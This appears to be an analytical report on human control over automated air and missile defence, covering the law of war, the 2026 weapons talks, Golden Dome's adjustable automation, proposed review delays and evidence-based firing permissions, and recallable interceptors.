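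The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but in 2023 the Pentagon changed its law of war manual so that people and objects are presumed protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Britain ratified it with a statement that the presumption applies only to substantial doubt that remains after the required checks and doesn't override a commander's duty to protect troops.

Under these texts, the test is which checks were feasible, and that depends on the time available. None of them expresses doubt as a probability. In the sea-skimming example, 25 seconds of extra checking early on raised the risk to the ship by 0.64 percentage points, while 14 seconds near the end raised it by 16 points. A captain would therefore have a much weaker excuse for skipping the early check than the late one. A manual on air and missile warfare that a group of experts published through Harvard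 University in 2009 lists what a crew should consider, including visual identification, answers to radio warnings, radar and infrared signatures, IFF, height, speed, course and information from air traffic control. The list isn't binding, but a crew that ignored a source it could have used in seconds would have trouble arguing that it had done everything feasible.

Civil aircraft have further protection. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, killing 269 people, governments added Article 3 bis to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. It says states must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight and must not endanger the people on board when intercepting one. The article doesn't change states' rights under the UN Charter, including self-defence, so it doesn't clearly forbid shooting down an airliner that hijackers are using as a weapon.

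Honest mistakes are a harder case because the article contains no exception for them. In a 1996 settlement, the United States paid $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air 655 without accepting legal liability. In May 2025, ICAO's governing council found that Russia had breached the article in the 2014 destruction of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, which killed 298 people. That decision makes it hard to argue that the article stops applying when there is fighting on the ground.

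These laws protect civilians but do little for friendly military aircraft. The presumption in favour of civilians would not have protected the jet that USS Gettysburg shot down, because it was not a civilian object. The protections that applied to it were the Navy's own rules and the directive's provisions on unintended engagements.

### What the 2026 weapons talks decided

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that also covers mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that countries agreed to spend two years working on an instrument and left open whether it would be legally binding. The United States and Russia opposed a binding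 agreement, and delegates replaced "negotiate" with "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

The conference appears to have decided nothing specific about defensive systems. The coming talks are supposed to separate weapons that the law already prohibits from those that states can regulate, and an automatic gun that fires at missiles would most likely be in the second group. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that even Stop Killer Robots, a coalition campaigning for a treaty, wants to ban only weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest.

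Restrictions could still affect air defence considerably. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, has proposed limits on where and for how long autonomous weapons operate, including keeping them away from civilians. A warship alone at sea could easily meet that last requirement, but a battery defending a city with an open airport could not, even though it may have the most people to protect.

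### Is the defensive exemption justified?

Bode and Watts argue that air defence has already weakened human control over the use of force. They say armed forces automated one function after another over several decades, until the operator's role was only to approve or veto the system's proposals. Because few people objected, this minimal role became an accepted standard without any public decision. They think operators need to understand how the system works, know what is happening around it, and be able to question its conclusions in the time available. Exempting defensive systems would mean accepting, without further debate, the practice they think most needs scrutiny.

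The argument for the exemption is that the crew has little time and the targets are unmanned. Against the faster sea-skimming missile in the earlier example, the crew had 19.6 seconds to take its only shot, and a raid of 20 such missiles would leave about a second for each. The ship may have 300 people on board, so requiring individual approval could lead to deaths without protecting anyone.

The shootdowns of 2003 and 2024 suggest that requiring approval would also achieve little if the crew didn't know about faults in its equipment. Bode and Watts's three conditions address this more directly than a rule about who fires. The directive already requires much of what they ask for, including understandable displays and operators trained in the system's limitations.

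Exempt systems skip only the review in which senior officials check that the requirements have been met. In that review, officials must verify that the system's design and the plan for using it account for "risks to non-targets", which for an air defence system include risks to airliners and friendly aircraft. The exemption depends on how urgent the attack is, what the system targets and whom it defends. Skipping the review makes most sense when few other aircraft are nearby, but the exemption doesn't require this, so a Patriot battery beside a busy airport can qualify as well as a cruiser alone in mid-ocean.

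## Plans for automation that rises with the threat

The planners of Golden Dome, the national missile defence that the United States is building, want operators to be able to switch on automatic fire for a whole country's defences, as a captain can for one warship. They also want operators to be able to change that choice as an attack develops.

### What officials have said

General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, told reporters and industry on 11 August 2026 that operators would choose how much automation to use, "from none to fully automated", and would want more of it as a fight became too fast for people, according to Defense Daily. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) reports that he told an Air and Space Forces Association conference on 14 September that control in peacetime could be "100% human-in-the-loop", with more automation as the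 threat accelerated.

Others go further. Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, wants an automated network that can detect a threat and respond in milliseconds, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*. Saving milliseconds would change almost nothing in most of the engagements examined earlier, because the sensors needed seconds to gather evidence. Michael Hiatt, technology chief of Epirus, which sells anti-drone microwave weapons, expects people to start inside the loop and end up outside it. Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, reports that Hiatt sees operators' trust as the main obstacle.

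It isn't clear what "none" would mean on Guetlein's scale. He also said that AI would be part of the system's foundation, so an operator who approved every shot would still be choosing among tracks that software had assembled and perhaps labelled. The crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had that kind of control. Patriot had separate settings for identification and engagement, and a single scale could hide the difference between them.

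### What the 2026 tests covered

The programme had held two large tests by August, one in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, Guetlein's deputy, said the tests checked software and new links between sensors and weapons, and were meant to be the biggest yet. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that "bigger and more complex" tests should follow within a year if Congress provides the money. Officials haven't said how much automation the tests used, or whether they included friendly aircraft or faulty IFF.

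Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support Golden Dome, complain that its published contracts pay for sensors and interceptors but not for the rule that connects them, or for a way to rehearse and test that rule. Gibson's account suggests that the programme has at least begun testing the connections, but sending a track to a launcher quickly doesn't determine whether the launcher should fire.

The first version of Golden Dome may need less automation than the speeches imply. Guetlein said in September that the stage due in 2028 would focus on an attack by a "rogue nation" or one aimed at the country's leadership, and that the full system would follow by 2035, according to Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome*. People would have minutes to authorize firing at a few long-range missiles in midcourse, but far less time if space-based interceptors had to hit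 a missile during its boost phase.

American forces overseas may also use the control system, according to Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* (2026). That could repeat the mistake of Patriot's designers, who used firing logic meant for the edge of space in airspace full of friendly aircraft.

### Who turns the dial

Gopalaswamy and Dant object that Guetlein has described a slider without explaining who decides that the threat has accelerated. They also ask which engagements the system would then refuse, and what would happen if an enemy learned what moves the slider. In his August remarks, Guetlein gave the choice to operators, but he didn't specify how senior the operator must be, what evidence would justify more automation, or who would reduce it afterwards.

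An attacker could gain by triggering a higher level of automation. Suppose operators switch to automatic fire when missiles arrive faster than people can approve shots. If each approval takes ten seconds and each missile allows 19.6 seconds, like the faster sea-skimming missile in the earlier example, one operator can approve only one shot in time. Two simultaneous tracks would therefore force the switch. The attacker could create them with cheap decoys or forged data while friendly aircraft were in the air. In the coastal simulation by Borghoff and colleagues, only the supervisor's refusal stopped a mission against a forged drone, so a system that had removed the supervisor would have launched.

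An enemy could also do the opposite and try to keep the automation level low. It could send single drones for several nights, until the defenders were used to approving each shot, and then launch a large salvo before anyone raised it.

Senator Jacky Rosen asked Guetlein in April how the programme would prevent jamming and cyber interference from weakening the defence. He answered that it had several layers, so that no single failure would disable it, and that some parts could work disconnected from the network (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities*, 2026). Spare layers protect better against lost data than against false data, which a network can deliver to every battery at once. A disconnected battery also needs a rule for what to do with its last automation setting, since it won't receive word that the raid is over.

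Automation needs to be lowered promptly after an attack because friendly aircraft often return just then. On the night USS Gettysburg fired at American jets, there was confusion over whether the Houthi attack had ended. The crew fired without an automatic mode, but a system whose automation was raised quickly and lowered slowly would still be firing automatically during the same dangerous period. Commanders could make any increase in automation expire after a set time unless someone renewed it.

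### An unknown track and a faulty IFF

Suppose a radar at an air base picks up a track 30 km away, flying at 250 m/s straight towards the runway. It might be a cruise missile, or one of the base's own jets returning damaged. The track hasn't answered IFF, but the equipment has been losing replies all morning. The base's interceptors fly at 900 m/s and can't hit anything within 5 km, as in the earlier example. The crew can fire as late as 94 seconds after detection, or 81 seconds if it wants time to check the result and fire again.

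This track alone does not justify automatic fire, because a person has more than a minute to decide. But if operators had raised the level of automation to deal with twenty other tracks, the system might fire at this one within seconds. It would be safer to give each track its own deadline. Software would calculate the latest useful launch time and leave the decision to a person until then, presenting the most urgent tracks first.

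Gopalaswamy and Dant want people to write the machine's rules in advance and rehearse them. Their model is Israel's Home Front Command, which can issue warnings seconds after a radar detection without anyone's approval, under rules it has practised against thousands of real launches. But a rule that works for sirens may be much too loose for interceptors, because a false engagement can kill a pilot, while a false warning sends people to a shelter. Golden Dome's crews also won't have thousands of real attacks on the United States to practise on.

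At the base, a rule to fire at anything fast, inbound and silent would destroy the damaged jet. If the rule also required that the IFF equipment had recently received a reply from a known friendly aircraft, the track would go to the crew instead. Rehearsals can reveal that such a condition is missing, but only if the people running them break the IFF on purpose.

**Limits by target type or zone.** A commander could allow automatic fire only at ballistic missiles. The system would not fire at this track, because it flies level at the speed of a jet, but the crew would still have to recognise a cruise missile in time. Limits by type fail if the software gets the type wrong, as Patriot's did in 2003. A commander could also allow automatic fire only within a set zone. A zone around the runway would protect the jet less well, because the jet has to enter it to land. Zones make more sense over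 open water that friendly aircraft have no reason to cross.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an American policy group, wants Congress to require that a person have at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. Commanders could waive the delay if they notified Congress, according to the longer of two ARI papers. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes exempting time-critical defensive systems, such as those that shoot down rockets, shells and "other inbound intercepts", on the grounds that physics limits the time to respond and the target is a projectile.

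At the base, a five-second delay for review would do almost no harm. But if the computer labelled the track a cruise missile rather than an aircraft, the exemption would apply and nobody would have to review it. In 2003 and 2024, crews shot down friendly jets that they or their computers had mistaken for missiles, so an exemption for missiles would remove the review in just those cases. Congress could instead exempt a shot only if the delay would take away the defender's last chance to fire. The unknown track would then get its five-second review until 89 seconds after detection, whatever its label.

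The choice of five seconds is based mainly on a study of drivers taking back control of automated cars. With less than about three seconds, drivers could form hardly any picture of the traffic, and time beyond seven seconds helped little. ARI also cites research finding that position reports about ten seconds late made it harder to identify friendly forces, and treats this as evidence for an upper limit. But an operator who studies a live display for ten seconds isn't using ten-second-old data. The driving study is more relevant, although a driver can see the road, while an air defence operator sees symbols that a computer has already interpreted.

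ARI acknowledges that time alone doesn't guarantee sound judgement, and participants in the earlier aircraft-identification experiments often followed wrong advice even with seven or ten seconds to think. The rule also doesn't guarantee that an operator can spend the whole delay on one recommendation. If twenty recommendations appear together, their five-second delays can run at once, leaving a single operator an average of a quarter of a second for each.

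**Permissions tied to evidence quality.** Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, proposes that what a weapon's software may do without new human input should depend on the quality of its evidence. Designers would list the conditions required for the weapon to track, recommend a shot or fire. If a condition failed, the software would immediately lose that permission. The software would regain it only after good evidence had lasted for some time, an independent source had confirmed the evidence, or an operator had stepped in. Each permission would also be tied to specific data, so a change in the track before launch would cancel it.

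The arithmetic for Gettysburg's IFF supports this for the unknown track. If the track is equally likely to be hostile or friendly and the equipment hides half of the replies, silence makes it only about 66% likely to be hostile. That is below the 80% threshold, so the machine should lose its permission to fire. But the system has to detect that its IFF is failing, and Gettysburg's crew didn't know that theirs was. The right response also depends on the share of hostile tracks in the raid. If nine in ten are hostile, a silent track is still about 94% likely to be hostile with the same faulty equipment, and withdrawing automatic fire could do more harm than good.

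One objection is that an enemy would jam the sensors to stop the weapon from firing. Oktenli replies that leaving the weapon's authority unchanged wouldn't defeat the jamming and would only let the weapon fire on uncertain data. He wants designers to plan a reduced mode in which a weapon might keep tracking and could still engage some types of target if several of its own sensors agreed.

This works well against continuous jamming, but slow recovery makes it vulnerable to short bursts. If automatic fire returns only after 20 seconds of clean data, an enemy who jams for one second in every 20 can keep it off while transmitting only 5% of the time. Against the faster sea-skimming missile, one burst at the moment of detection would be enough, because the firing opportunity lasts only 19.6 seconds. Oktenli accepts that a short-range system under heavy attack needs a different recovery rule from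 a weapon operating near civilians, but doesn't propose a number for either.

Guetlein's dial and Oktenli's rule would often conflict. A large attack gives commanders a reason to increase automation, but it also brings jamming, damaged radars and a crowded sky, which make targets harder to identify. The two could work together if operators set an upper limit on the machine's authority and the evidence determined how much of that authority it had against each type of target. The system could then keep firing automatically at ballistic missiles when IFF failed, because nobody relies on IFF to recognise them, while the crew would decide whether to fire at any track that might be an aircraft.

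### Launching early and deciding late

A defender can also launch at once and keep deciding while the interceptor flies, if someone can still abort the interception. At the base, an interceptor launched ten seconds after detection would meet the track 24 seconds later, 21.5 km away. The crew could use most of those 24 seconds to identify the track without giving up an early interception.

Being able to abort an interceptor in flight can greatly reduce the expected loss. In the earlier example of a track with a 90% chance of being hostile, the expected loss was 51 for firing at once and about 37 for waiting. If the crew launches at once, identifies the track during the flight and destroys the interceptor if the track is friendly, the kill probability stays at 0.8 and the expected loss falls to 19. If one abort command in ten fails, the expected loss is about 22, still much lower than for waiting.

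Whether to launch first depends on the value of an interceptor. With the same figures, launching first is better than waiting if the track has more than about a 5% chance of being hostile. If scarcity raises the interceptor's value from 1 to 20, the chance must be above 50%. If the interceptor can return undamaged, launching first is worthwhile at much lower probabilities.

Designers also have to decide what an interceptor should do if it receives no further command after launch. It can continue unless someone stops it, which makes the person a supervisor on the loop, or turn away unless someone confirms the attack, which keeps a person in the loop. Using the earlier losses for a friend and an attacker, the threshold is again an 80% chance that the track is hostile. An interceptor that loses contact should therefore turn away if that chance was 60% at launch and continue if it was 90%. An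 enemy who discovers that interceptors turn away when they lose contact will have a strong reason to jam them.

The ability to recall interceptors would help in orbit too. The defence could launch at its first firing solution and keep assessing the rocket while the interceptor flew. It would also avoid the much heavier satellites that waiting requires in Wright's model. But a space-based interceptor can't return to its satellite, so every cancelled launch would use one up and leave a gap in the defence.

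### What people and machines do in a drone interception

Interceptor drones make late decisions easier because they fly slowly and carry cameras. Ukraine uses them against Shahed-type attack drones. Typically a radar finds the target, a person decides to launch, and a pilot flies the interceptor towards it by video. The pilot of a Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor that costs a few thousand dollars, can steer it all the way to the collision. On other models, a person chooses the object in the camera picture, and software locks on to it and steers through the last few hundred metres, where the fastest reactions are needed.

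Merops, an American system used in Ukraine, can use AI to navigate and close on a drone when jamming interrupts its own communications. Poland and Romania began to deploy it in late 2025. The American company Anduril designed its jet-powered Roadrunner-M to fly back and land if it isn't needed. Anduril promotes this as a way to launch at the first sign of a possible threat, before anyone has confirmed it.

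The camera may provide the evidence that the radar couldn't. Suppose an interceptor flying at 80 m/s approaches a drone flying at 50 m/s, and the pilot can recognise the drone from 500 m away. If they meet head-on, the pilot has about four seconds to recognise it and break off. If the interceptor comes from behind, the gap closes at only 30 m/s and the pilot has almost 17 seconds, but the chase takes longer and an attacking drone may get closer to its target.

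A swarm would leave less for the person to decide. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) simulated 50 attack drones approaching three protected zones defended by four weapons. Software trained by trial and error chose which drone each weapon should engage, and the defence suffered less damage on average than with a set of hand-written rules. Palmas presents the software as an aid that could advise a human operator. But each weapon recharged in half a second, so the four together could fire up to eight times a second. Nobody could review every choice at that rate, and a person could realistically approve the engagements only as a group. Every drone in the simulation was hostile, so the results don't show how the software would treat a friendly one.

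### What limits recall

The first limit is the interceptor's speed. Interceptors fast enough to catch missiles leave people little time to act after launch. At the base, one fired at the last useful moment would hit less than six seconds later. Slower interceptor drones leave more time but can't catch every target. An 80 m/s interceptor could meet a 130 m/s jet-powered attack drone head-on, but it couldn't catch up if it missed or turned away to let the pilot look again.

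The data link is a harder problem because jamming can block an order to stop. The longer ARI paper warns that the risk of unintended engagements is greatest where people cannot recall a weapon. Designers add automatic steering partly so that an interceptor can finish its attack under jamming. If a stop order cannot get through, the software must either complete the attack on the pilot's last judgement or abandon it. Better automatic steering makes the interceptor more likely to hit whatever the pilot chose, including a friendly drone chosen by mistake.

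A laser avoids much of this difficulty because it must stay on its target for several seconds to do serious damage, and the operator can switch it off before then. But it can engage only one target at a time, as Gopalaswamy and Dant point out, so while it is aimed at a doubtful track it cannot engage the others.

Cost and turnaround time limit recall even when the link works. Aborting a Patriot interceptor in flight may save a friendly aircraft, but it still uses up a missile worth about $4 million. A drone that can return avoids most of that cost but needs time to fly back and refuel. If each flight and turnaround takes 20 minutes, a base with six such drones can inspect 18 suspicious tracks an hour. An attacker who sends more decoys than that can keep all six busy without destroying any of them.
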